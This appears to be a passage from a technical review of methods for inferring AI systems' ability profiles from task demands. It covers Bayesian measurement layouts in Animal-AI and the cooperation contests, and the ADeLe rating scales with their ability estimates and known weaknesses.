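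An agent called Juohmaru succeeded on 54 percent of the tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50, its vision 0.92 and its noise level 0.26. Suppose that it faces a fairly large reward (*s* = 0.5) straight ahead at a distance of 2. The chance of coping with the navigation is logistic(2.50 − 2) = 0.62, and with the visual demand it is logistic(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.60. Their product is 0.38, and

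$$P(\text{success}) = 0.74 \times 0.38 + 0.26 \times 0.46 \approx 0.40$$

If the same reward starts behind the agent, the distance counts as 3, and the chance of success falls to 29 percent. These figures use only the average estimates. Juohmaru's navigation ability has a standard deviation of 1.08, and varying the ability by that much in either direction gives a chance of handling the first task's navigation between 36 and 83 percent. A full prediction averages over the whole sample of profiles.

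The equations predict success rates that are too low for the strongest agents. Vision cannot exceed 1.9, so even for the largest reward the vision term is at most logistic(1.9) = 0.87. Trrrrr, which won the contest, succeeded on 99 percent of the tasks, but the equations give it only a 63 percent chance on a task in the middle of both ranges. Noise cannot explain the difference, because ν is only 0.01 for such an agent. Multiplying each difference between ability and demand by a slope would fix this. A slope of 4, for instance, would raise the highest possible vision term to 0.999 and Juohmaru's 40 percent to 67 percent.

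The published equations contain no slope. Either Burden and colleagues used one they did not publish, or their model underestimated the best agents. Until that is settled, a reader can trust the order of the abilities more than any single predicted percentage.

### What the layout added for 68 agents

The profiles revealed differences between agents with similar total scores. Cocel succeeded on 36 percent of the tasks and ocorcoll-AI on 39 percent. Cocel's estimates were 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision, while ocorcoll-AI's were 1.65 and 0.31. Cocel apparently saw small rewards but could not reach distant ones, and ocorcoll-AI had the opposite difficulty. Burden and colleagues obtained both estimates from the same 69 tasks, without testing the two abilities separately.

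To check the profiles, they withheld a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest and predicted the withheld results. They repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25. For agents that succeeded on 20 to 70 percent of the tasks, the layout had lower Brier scores than a prediction based only on the agent's average success rate. For agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, that average is already a very good prediction. The layout's vision term also stops at 0.87, which would worsen its predictions for the strongest agents.

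Beating the average is an easy test, since any method that uses distance and size should pass it if those features matter. The 68 agents also provide fewer than 68 independent tests. Eleven of them each succeeded on 26 percent of the tasks and received almost identical profiles, perhaps because their developers had started from the same example agent. The larger problem with this first study is that nobody knew the agents' true abilities, so the profiles could not be checked against them.

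### Thirty agents with known abilities

For their second study, Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object permanence tasks. Team B built a layout and inferred the agents' profiles without knowing how Team A had designed the agents. This is a fairer test than the simulation by Prunty and colleagues, because Team A generated the results from plain rules, such as "95 percent success, but 10 percent if there is lava", rather than from Team B's equations.

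The 2,188 tasks came from three kinds of animal experiment, with simpler tasks as controls. In the *cup* tasks, based on a test for primates, a reward drops out of sight and the agent has to commit to one of several ramps. In the *grid* tasks, the reward falls into one of up to 12 holes. In the *chick* tasks, based on an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward changes direction in the dark. When the lights come back on, the reward could be in only one place.

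Team B's layout has seven abilities. Those for ramps, platforms and lava are each the chance of coping when that obstacle is present. Vision and navigation on flat ground work much as before, and memory is an S-shaped function of ability minus the number of seconds for which the reward is hidden. For a hidden reward, the remaining part is

$$\text{finding it} = \text{memory} \times \text{logistic}(O - 4k)$$

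where *O* is the object permanence ability and *k* is the number of possible hiding places. (The formula in the paper's table lacks a term, and this version follows the explanation that accompanies it.) The chance of success is the product of all the parts, adjusted for noise.

Psychologists usually treat object permanence as something an individual has or lacks. This layout effectively treats it as a count of hiding places. Before accounting for memory and the other demands, an agent with *O* = 36 has a 98 percent chance of success with eight places, a 50 percent chance with nine and a 2 percent chance with ten. Team A had given one agent full object permanence but made it easily confused by many hiding places. The layout's estimate of its object permanence was 36 out of 48.4, and Team B described it as having slightly low object permanence. That inference is plausible, as Burden and colleagues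 say, but it depends on the layout's definition of object permanence.

Team B described about 75 percent of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had one specific weakness. The agent that failed in the presence of lava received a lava ability of 0.08 and nearly perfect scores for everything else. Another agent had a 50 percent chance of passing each task, whatever the demands. The layout correctly gave it a noise level of 0.98 and left its abilities very uncertain.

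The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents that Team A designed using only features in Team B's layout.

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with no missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
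| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An error of 0.28 is large, because always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Having the right features more than halved the error for object permanence and for platforms, but the error for memory did not fall and the error for vision rose. Burden and colleagues do not explain the increase for vision, but with only 13 agents, one or two bad estimates could account for it.

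### The agents that fooled the layout

Two of the invented agents had no object permanence and went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This rule works on every task except some of the chick tasks, where the reward moves in the dark. Team B concluded that both agents had object permanence, and the layout gave both the highest possible level.

The data contained evidence against them, but only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that required object permanence, and the layout gave each of these no more weight than any other task. One agent succeeded on 99 percent of all tasks, so its few failures looked like noise. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Another remedy would be to add a feature that records whether going to the last visible position is enough to succeed. Both remedies require the modeller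 to have already thought of this trick.

Missing features caused a different mistake with an agent that passed the cup tasks and the basic navigation tasks but failed everything else. The layout's features did not include the kind of task. Among the object permanence tasks, only the cup tasks have no platforms, so the layout indicated that the agent had trouble with platforms and weak object permanence, although Team A had built in no difficulty with platforms. The layout still predicted this agent's results on withheld tasks almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average, because platforms and the kind of task went together in those tasks too. The prediction would have failed on a cup task with platforms.

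The layout's Brier score was lower than that of the average for 21 of the 30 agents, equal for 4 and higher for 5. Two of those five were the agents that imitated object permanence. Another passed each task 90 percent of the time, and no method can be expected to beat the average for such an agent.

### Cooperation in the Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later applied layouts to a much vaguer set of abilities. They analysed a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds in which agents interact with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested their entries on 51 new scenarios. They had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands related to cooperation, such as reciprocity or following conventions.

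Tešić and colleagues could not use all 16 labels. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so they kept one label from each group. The "teaching" ability in their results could therefore be an ability to sanction others, and the contest data cannot distinguish the two. The researchers also dropped labels that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder, and were left with seven.

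In their layout, each entry has an ability θ between 0 and 1 for each demand, and a *base chance* ρ that applies when a demand is absent. The expected score on a scenario is the product

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\right]$$

where δ is 1 if the demand is present and 0 if it is not. Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones had higher abilities for reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. According to the contest's organisers, the winner had used a hand-written strategy for each world. Tešić and colleagues suspect that leading teams won partly by doing well in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

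This may be true, but the equation makes the pattern likely even if it isn't. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so ρ enters the product several times and largely determines the total score. An entry that scores high overall will nearly always have a high base chance, however well it cooperates.

The equation also affects the estimated abilities. Suppose two entries both score 0.50 on scenarios that demand only cooperation, but their base chances are 0.95 and 0.90. Without any demands, they would score 0.95⁷ = 0.70 and 0.90⁷ = 0.48. Their scores of 0.50 then imply a cooperation ability of 0.50/0.95⁶ = 0.68 for the first entry and 0.50/0.90⁶ = 0.94 for the second. The second looks far more cooperative, although both do equally well when cooperation is required. A high ability in this layout means that a demand lowers the entry's score only slightly compared with its own performance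 elsewhere, which doesn't show that it cooperates better than a rival.

Tešić and colleagues compared the layout's predictions with those of three *assessors*, statistical models that predict scores from the same labels without estimating abilities. For most entries, the layout and the assessors both predicted scores better than the entry's average score did. For several entries, none of them predicted well, so Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the profiles of entries for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They had divided the data by groups of five episodes, not by scenario, so the predictions were mostly for further episodes of scenarios used to fit the models, and the comparison gives little evidence of how well the models would predict scores in new situations.

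### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest tested how agents built on language models cooperate in conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted scaffolds for the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games on a reality show.

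The organisers improved on Melting Pot by fixing the labels for each setting before the contest began, but for the layout they again kept only the labels associated with lower scores. They added the setting itself and whether the agent's own kind was in the majority or the minority. In the resulting profiles, the top agents differed from a simple comparison agent mainly in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

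The finding about persuasion is hard to interpret because the organisers listed persuasion as a demand of every setting except haggling. An agent that does well in the other four settings will therefore get a high persuasion estimate, whatever the reason for its success.

The layout predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For some agents, all three did worse than predicting the agent's average score every time. XGBoost had the same information as the layout but could learn any combination of labels that affects the scores, not only those the layout's equations allow. Its advantage means that the data contained regularities that those equations did not represent.

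Tešić and colleagues answer the charge that a layout is just a less accurate predictor by arguing that a capability should stay the same when the mix of tasks changes, whereas the coefficients of a regression depend on that mix. XGBoost can even learn that an agent succeeds at low and high demands and fails in between, which makes no sense for an ability. This is a good reason to want a layout, but a layout's estimates are independent of the mix only if its equations are right, as the invented agent with the supposed platform problem shows. One can test the equations by estimating profiles on one range of tasks and predicting results on harder or differently composed ones. Burden and colleagues expect layouts to hold up when the mix changes, but neither of their studies tested this.

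### What the modeller has to supply

Without a crowd's results, the modeller has to rely on assumptions instead, including the prior. Burden and colleagues chose priors that made every value in the range equally likely, to avoid favouring any particular ability level. The table compares the averages and standard deviations implied by those priors for any agent with those estimated for Juohmaru after 69 tasks.

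| | Before any results | Juohmaru after 69 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (0 to 5.3) | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 2.50 ± 1.08 |
| Vision (0 to 1.9) | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| Left-right bias | 0 ± 1 | 0.14 ± 0.85 |
| Noise (0 to 1) | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |

Apart from the noise level, the estimates have hardly moved from the prior. Juohmaru may be an average agent, but 69 results were too few to establish that, because weak vision and weak navigation can each explain the same failure. A different prior would have given a noticeably different profile. With the 2,188 tasks of the second study, the estimates were often very precise, and the prior mattered much less.

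More data do not correct a wrong list of features. Burden and colleagues advise modellers to treat wide uncertainty as a sign that there are too few tasks or that the layout lacks an important ability or bias, but this check can miss serious errors. One of the invented agents passed cup and navigation tasks 75 percent of the time and did badly on everything else. The layout gave a precise estimate of its platform ability, 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but Team A had not given the agent this weakness.

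A modeller can also list the right features and still get a task's demands wrong, because those demands may depend on the test-taker's method. Mislevy describes 530 pupils who subtracted mixed numbers such as 7⅔ − 5⅓. Some turned both numbers into fractions (23/3 − 16/3) and converted the answer back. Others subtracted the whole numbers and the fractions separately. The first method requires conversion even when the second would be trivial, and the second sometimes requires borrowing. Mislevy's network therefore includes an unobserved variable for the pupil's usual method, and the skills needed for each of the 15 problems depend on it.

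Burden and colleagues hope to avoid assumptions about an agent's inner workings by considering only what the task requires. This is reasonable for distance, since any agent has to cover the ground between itself and the reward, but less convincing for memory. An agent that turns to face the correct wall before the reward disappears, and then walks straight ahead, doesn't need to remember anything, however long the reward stays hidden. A layout that measures memory demand by the length of the delay would greatly overestimate this agent's memory.

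Task demands are easy to quantify in Animal-AI because its designers set every distance and hiding time. A chemistry question or a legal document has no such measurements, so a modeller needs another source of demands, such as ratings on written scales.

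## Rating the demands of any task with written scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales of this kind for ordinary text questions. The method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". In April 2026, *Nature* published a version with the same title and many additional checks (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

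ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0, for a question that does not need the capability, to 5+, for a very high demand. Every level has a written description and three example questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The table shows the ratings for three of these questions, which are about the medical case of a 58-year-old man, a Baron Todd and a population.

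| Scale | Medical case | Baron Todd | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan (finding things in a body of information) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking (regulating one's own thought processes) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
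| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling (what others believe, want and feel) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences (medicine, law, engineering) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 | 0 |
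| Knowledge of social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last two scales rate features of the question other than the capabilities it needs. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. It matters because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. *Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. It matters because longer tasks give more chances for error. Someone who gets 98 percent of simple additions right has only an 82 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, although ten additions need no more mathematical ability than one. A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 for a question with four equally tempting options.

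Zhou and colleagues wanted level 3 in medicine to be as demanding as level 3 in logic, so they used one rule of thumb for all the scales. A question is at level *l* if a random group of 10ˡ people has a 95 percent chance of including someone who can answer it. Under this rule, about 26 percent of people can answer a level 1 question, 3 percent a level 2 question, and 3 in 100,000 a level 5 question. For the knowledge scales, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

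### From ratings to an ability level

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first set aside every question rated higher on another scale. The medical question therefore counts only towards applied science, at level 5, and the population question only towards identifying relevant information, at level 2. The Baron Todd question's highest ratings are tied at level 3 on attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts towards all three.

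They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

Here *d* is the demand, *k* is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and *a* is the model's ability, defined as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the filter kept 3,785 questions for natural science, and the curve gave an ability of 4.3. So the model should correctly answer about half of the questions at a demand of 4.3, most of those at level 3 and fewer than half of those at level 5.

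Llama answered 62 percent of these questions correctly. If a tester repeated all the level-5 questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40 percent, but the success rate at level 5, the curve and the ability would stay the same. The method's main attraction is that, in principle, an ability does not change when the proportion of easy and hard questions changes. The ability also does not depend on which other models took the test. As a check, Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions whose ratings closely resembled those of other questions. The remaining 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles.

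The fit includes an invented data point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail completely, and this point has as much weight as all the real levels combined. Some published abilities are above 5, although no question is rated above 5. These abilities come from extending the curve beyond the data towards the invented point, so they show that a model is strong but not exactly how strong.

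The other choice affects weak models. To avoid negative abilities, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is

$$\text{ability} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1+e^{ka}\right)$$

When the slope *k* is 1 and the 50 percent point *a* is 4.3, the area under the curve is 4.31, almost equal to *a*. But for a model with a flat curve, for example with *k* at 0.3 and *a* at 1, the area is 2.85, well above *a*. The oldest models in the study often failed even at the lowest demands, so it would be wrong to read their ability scores as the level at which they succeed half the time.

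### What the benchmarks demanded

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found two common faults. A benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels on the capability it is meant to measure, and *specificity* if they also make large demands on other capabilities. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, had too narrow a range of demands to separate weaker from stronger models.

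The *Nature* version applies the same analysis to 12 benchmarks cited in arguments about whether language models can reason. Most questions in MATH500 are at levels 2 and 3 for quantitative and logical reasoning, so a high score does not show advanced reasoning. The six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad are mostly at levels 4 and 5, so a model can do well on MATH500 and badly on the Olympiad without contradiction. In RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, models did worse when they had to write proofs than when they had to give a number. The proof version demands slightly more reasoning but much more verbal expression, so poor reasoning need not be the cause of the lower scores.

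On the benchmark OlymMATH, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 62 percent on the easy half and 13 percent on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning ratings, which rise from mostly 3 to mostly 4. These levels are close to the model's ability, where the curve of its success rate against demand is steepest. A rise in reasoning demand would lower the score, but the average rise is less than one level. If the curve had a slope of 1, even a full level would lower the score only from 62 percent to about 37. Either the curve is much steeper than that, or other demands that also rose caused much of the drop.

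### Fifteen ability profiles

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, the oldest, had the lowest abilities, and OpenAI's o1 generally had the highest. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, as one would expect, and also at mind modelling and identifying relevant information. The evidence on mind modelling is limited because only about 300 questions counted towards that scale.

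Abilities rose only slightly between the two largest models in the Llama family, which have 90 and 405 billion parameters. Their average scores show the same pattern, rising from 65 to 68 percent. Average scores near 100 percent might hide such a pattern because they have little room to rise, but these scores were far below that limit.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. For each model they trained a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, on the 19 ratings and the model's results. They compared it with other methods on familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training, and on entire benchmarks left out of the training. As in the SkillEval study, each score is how often a method ranks a success above a failure. Predicting the model's average for every question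 would score 50 percent, the same as guessing. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the better ones. Those for the two methods that use the question's text come from the preprint.

| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe ratings | 83.8% | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| Question text, read by a retrained Llama model | 84.0% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
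| Question text, as an average of word meanings | 80.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| One rating of overall difficulty by GPT-4o | 72.9% | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 74.2% | 70.1% | 64.4% |

(For the difficulty rating, the supplement's captions seem to swap the last two columns. The order here follows the ADeLe figures that the captions quote.)

On familiar tasks, the retrained Llama model did as well as the ratings, but it fell further behind as the questions became less familiar. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard. The three ratings unrelated to capability reach 74.2 percent on familiar tasks on their own, but they overlap with the others, and leaving them out lowers the full score only to 82.7 percent.

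The random forest learns directly which ratings go with failure, without using the ability estimates. Its accuracy therefore supports the ratings, but not the claim that a model has a logic ability of 4 or a medical ability of 3.

A separate test in the supplement does use the abilities. It calculates logistic(ability − demand) for each scale, then averages the 18 results together with a value for guessing. The formula worked best with an average between the arithmetic and the geometric mean, scoring 75.7 percent on the full set of questions, only a little above the 72.9 percent for a single difficulty rating. Its predicted success rates were also off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 1 for the random forest.

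The formula is crude because it ignores how steep each model's curves are and, unlike the forest, was not trained on the results. The same formula scored 67 to 70 percent with two older rating systems, one of them Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. ADeLe's abilities therefore do contain useful information, but they are much less well supported than the headline predictions suggest.

### Equal demands and understated abilities

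The ability estimate uses only a task's highest demand. This is correct only if that demand alone determines whether a model succeeds. The estimate is wrong under the conjunctive rule, where a model has to meet each demand separately.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3.85 in both logic and medicine, and every curve has a slope of 1. It meets a level-3 demand in either subject 70 percent of the time, so it succeeds on a question that demands level 3 in both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. The filter keeps this question for both subjects because neither rating is higher than the other. If every question had equal demands in the two subjects, each curve would cross 50 percent at 2.97, and the method would understate both abilities by 0.88 levels. With three equal demands, as in the Baron Todd question, the error would be 1.35 levels.

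Demands just below the highest also lower the chance of success. If a question needs level 3 in logic and level 2 in five other capabilities, and the model has an ability of 3.85 in all six, its chance of success is 34 percent, compared with 70 percent if the question needed only logic.

Equal demands also make profiles flatter than they should be. A model with an ability of 5 in logic and 2 in medicine passes 88 percent of questions that need only level-3 logic, but 24 percent of those that also need level-3 medicine. Failures on the second group lower its estimated logic ability. A user looking for a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses would therefore see a smaller contrast than there is.

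Zhou and colleagues reply that questions with a single demand are so rare that using only those would discard most of the data. They also argue that their filter does not assume any particular rule for combining abilities. That may be true of the filter, but interpreting the 50 percent point as the level of one ability does assume such a rule. They concede in the supplement that the estimates depend on how often different demands occur together in the set of questions.

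This limits the claim that the mix of questions does not matter. The model succeeds on 70 percent of level-3 logic questions that need little else, and on 49 percent of those that also need level-3 medicine. If the two kinds are equally common, its success rate at logic level 3 is 59.5 percent. If a new benchmark raises the share of the second kind to 90 percent, the rate falls to about 51 percent, even though every question still has a logic rating of 3. The estimate holds when more questions of the same kinds are added at a given level, but it may not when the new questions combine demands differently.

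How much this matters depends on the true rule for combining abilities. If the weakest ability alone decides the result, and all the abilities are equal, equal demands do no harm. In the test of the simple formula, the best average gave low values extra weight without letting the lowest decide everything, which suggests that the true rule is somewhere in between.

### Comparing level 3 with level 3

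The filter also has to compare levels on different scales. If the applied science scale were two levels too strict, the medical question would really be at level 3 for applied science. Its highest demand would then be natural science, at level 4, so the filter would have put it in the wrong curve.

The rule about groups of 10ˡ people is supposed to prevent this, but the ratings do not always follow it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be at level 4 for mind modelling. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Most children can answer correctly by about age five, but only about 3 people in 10,000 should be able to meet a level-4 demand.

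A question about a celebrity who has to decide whether to respond to gossip shows the same problem. Both the human raters and GPT-4o put it at level 5 for mind modelling. Yet GPT-4o answered it correctly, and many newspaper readers probably could too. Zhou and colleagues say that in such cases the human and GPT-4o ratings may both be wrong, or something outside the scales may have affected the result.

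Even accurate ratings of human difficulty might be a poor guide for AI, because a skill that is rare among people, such as knowing organic chemistry, may be easy for a language model. Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels have no true values to check them against, and they point to the predictions as the better test. They also found that, among the questions that pass each scale's filter, higher ratings went with less success on 17 of the 18 scales.

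Spatial reasoning was the exception. If success on spatial tasks does not fall as the rated demand rises, we cannot tell from the data alone where it will drop to 50 percent. The downward slope of the fitted curve then depends heavily on the invented failures at level 20, so the estimates of spatial ability are not very reliable.

### A language model as the rater

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, with three of them rating each question. They then met to settle large disagreements. All five co-wrote the study, so they knew the scales better than an outsider would.

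The measure of agreement, *r*_WG, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. It averaged 0.83 among the people before their meeting, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the levels they then agreed on. These are good scores, but two raters who always differed by exactly one level would also score about 0.83. Easy cases also raise the scores. For mind modelling, both the people and GPT-4o rated 27 of the 50 questions at level 0. The figures therefore show that GPT-4o is usually within about one level of the human judgement, but an error of one level can change which questions pass the filter.

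Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes rated a question two or more levels above the human consensus, but never that far below it. For instance, it gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science, while people gave it a 0, presumably because they treated it as natural science. Shuffling the answer options of 200 questions changed the ratings very little.

Changing the rater also made little difference. Predictions for familiar tasks scored 83.5 percent with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and 80.3 percent with ratings from a much smaller Llama model. The method therefore does not rely on one company's model. Language models trained on similar text could still share the same misjudgements, so the human ratings remain important.

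GPT-4o both rated the questions and took the test, and its results were the most predictable of all 15 models, which also raises a worry about circularity. Its results were still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions, so GPT-4o's own ratings do not explain this, but the selection of questions might. Two language models graded the answers, and Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12 percent of the questions because the graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. They did not do the same for the other 14 models, so GPT-4o's results contain fewer doubtful grades.

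In another check, they asked whether GPT-4o tends to fail the questions that it rates differently from people. The correlation was −0.06 on average, which they take to mean that the two are mostly unrelated. But the correlations for individual scales range from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 questions per scale, about one of the 18 correlations should be beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five are. Rating errors and test failures may therefore be related on some scales, with positive and negative correlations canceling out in the average.

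### Using every demand at once

Prunty and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on ADeLe, combine ratings of this kind with a measurement layout, the Bayesian method for inferring one agent's abilities from its results and the demands of each task. They do not use the filter. The layout uses all the demands of a question together, so equal demands cause no special difficulty as long as the rule for combining them is right.

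They wrote 18 new scales for abilities that matter in most jobs, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 19,535 questions, and the researchers averaged the two sets of ratings. They dropped the scales for attention and for remembering to do things later because the two models' ratings on each were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.09. On the other 16 scales, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Even on the worst of these, the two models' ratings were within one level on 74 percent of the questions. Raters can evidently give similar ratings to most questions and still disagree about which are more demanding, which is another reason for caution about ADeLe's agreement scores.

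After merging the 16 scales into eight groups, Prunty and colleagues modelled the chance of success as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha + \text{softmin}(c_1-d_1,\ c_2-d_2,\ \dots)\big)$$

where *c* is the system's level on an ability, *d* is the question's demand, and α is a constant that makes all questions easier or harder. The soft minimum, again with τ = 1, gives most weight to the smallest margin and leaves out abilities that the question does not need.

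Their test on 20 simulated agents revealed a problem with the constant α. If every ability rises by 1 and α falls by 1, the predictions stay the same. One agent's results can therefore show which abilities are higher than others, but not how high they are overall. When each simulated agent had its own α, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12, compared with 0.92 for the shapes of the profiles. With a single α for all agents, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98.

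Sharing α works so well here because the simulated agents all had the same α, which may not be true of real systems. If a real system often makes formatting mistakes, whatever the question demands, the model will give it a lower level on every ability. Estimating α from all the systems together also means that adding a seventh could change the scores of the other six, which is the kind of population dependence that measurement layouts were supposed to avoid.

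The importance of each ability is also hard to determine. If planning matters more than the other abilities, the model should multiply an agent's planning level by some weight before subtracting the demand. But a weight of 1 and a level of 3 have the same effect on every question as a weight of 1.5 and a level of 2, so it's impossible to tell from one agent's results which is right. Prunty and colleagues therefore set every weight to 1. If the true weight were 1.5, an agent they place at level 3 would really be at level 2. They suggest that data from many agents could help, but this would also require assuming how widely levels vary between agents.

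If the weight instead multiplied the whole margin, *c* − *d*, questions with widely different demands could separate the two, because a larger weight makes success fall faster as demand rises. On some scales, the available questions don't vary enough for this. For language, 97 percent are at level 1 or 2.

### Six systems compared

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Gemini models from Google and three models from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). The table gives the six models' average level on each group of abilities. The last column shows how hard it was to separate the estimate from that of another ability. Values near 1 mean that the two could hardly be distinguished using the data.

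| Ability | Questions that need it | Average level | Strongest correlation with another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 99% | 5.59 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.08 | 0.23 |
| Language | 100% | 4.02 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 3.70 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 1.99 | 0.61 |
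| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that current systems are strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. This sounds plausible, but it compares levels on different scales. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they say they do not assume that a level 4 on one scale is as demanding as a level 4 on another. Without that assumption, estimates of 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence do not show that the systems are better at semantic memory, because the scale for object permanence might be stricter. The three lowest estimates are also the hardest to separate from others, and the highest is above every demand in the battery, because no question reaches level 5.

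Comparing different systems on the same scale is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 for action planning, while the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 2.37. The two were much closer in information integration and control, at 4.90 and 5.06, and well ahead of the other four systems. The six systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. These figures describe the models on their own. An agent built around one could do better on some tasks, for instance if a separate program tracks objects the model would otherwise have to remember.

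## Testing whether an inferred ability is the one it is named after

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. A good statistical fit supports an estimate such as 4.25 for action planning, but it is only weak evidence that the estimate measures action planning. A factor called "memory" can reproduce a set of correlations perfectly even if it partly measures reading ability. Similarly, agents that just went to the last place where they had seen a reward received the highest possible level of object permanence.

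### Defining a construct by its relations or by its effects

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term *construct validity* in the early 1950s, while deciding what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who both sat on the committee, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Most psychological qualities have no independent standard against which to check a test. A psychiatrist's rating of how rigid a patient is, for example, may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl therefore took a construct's meaning from what they called a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

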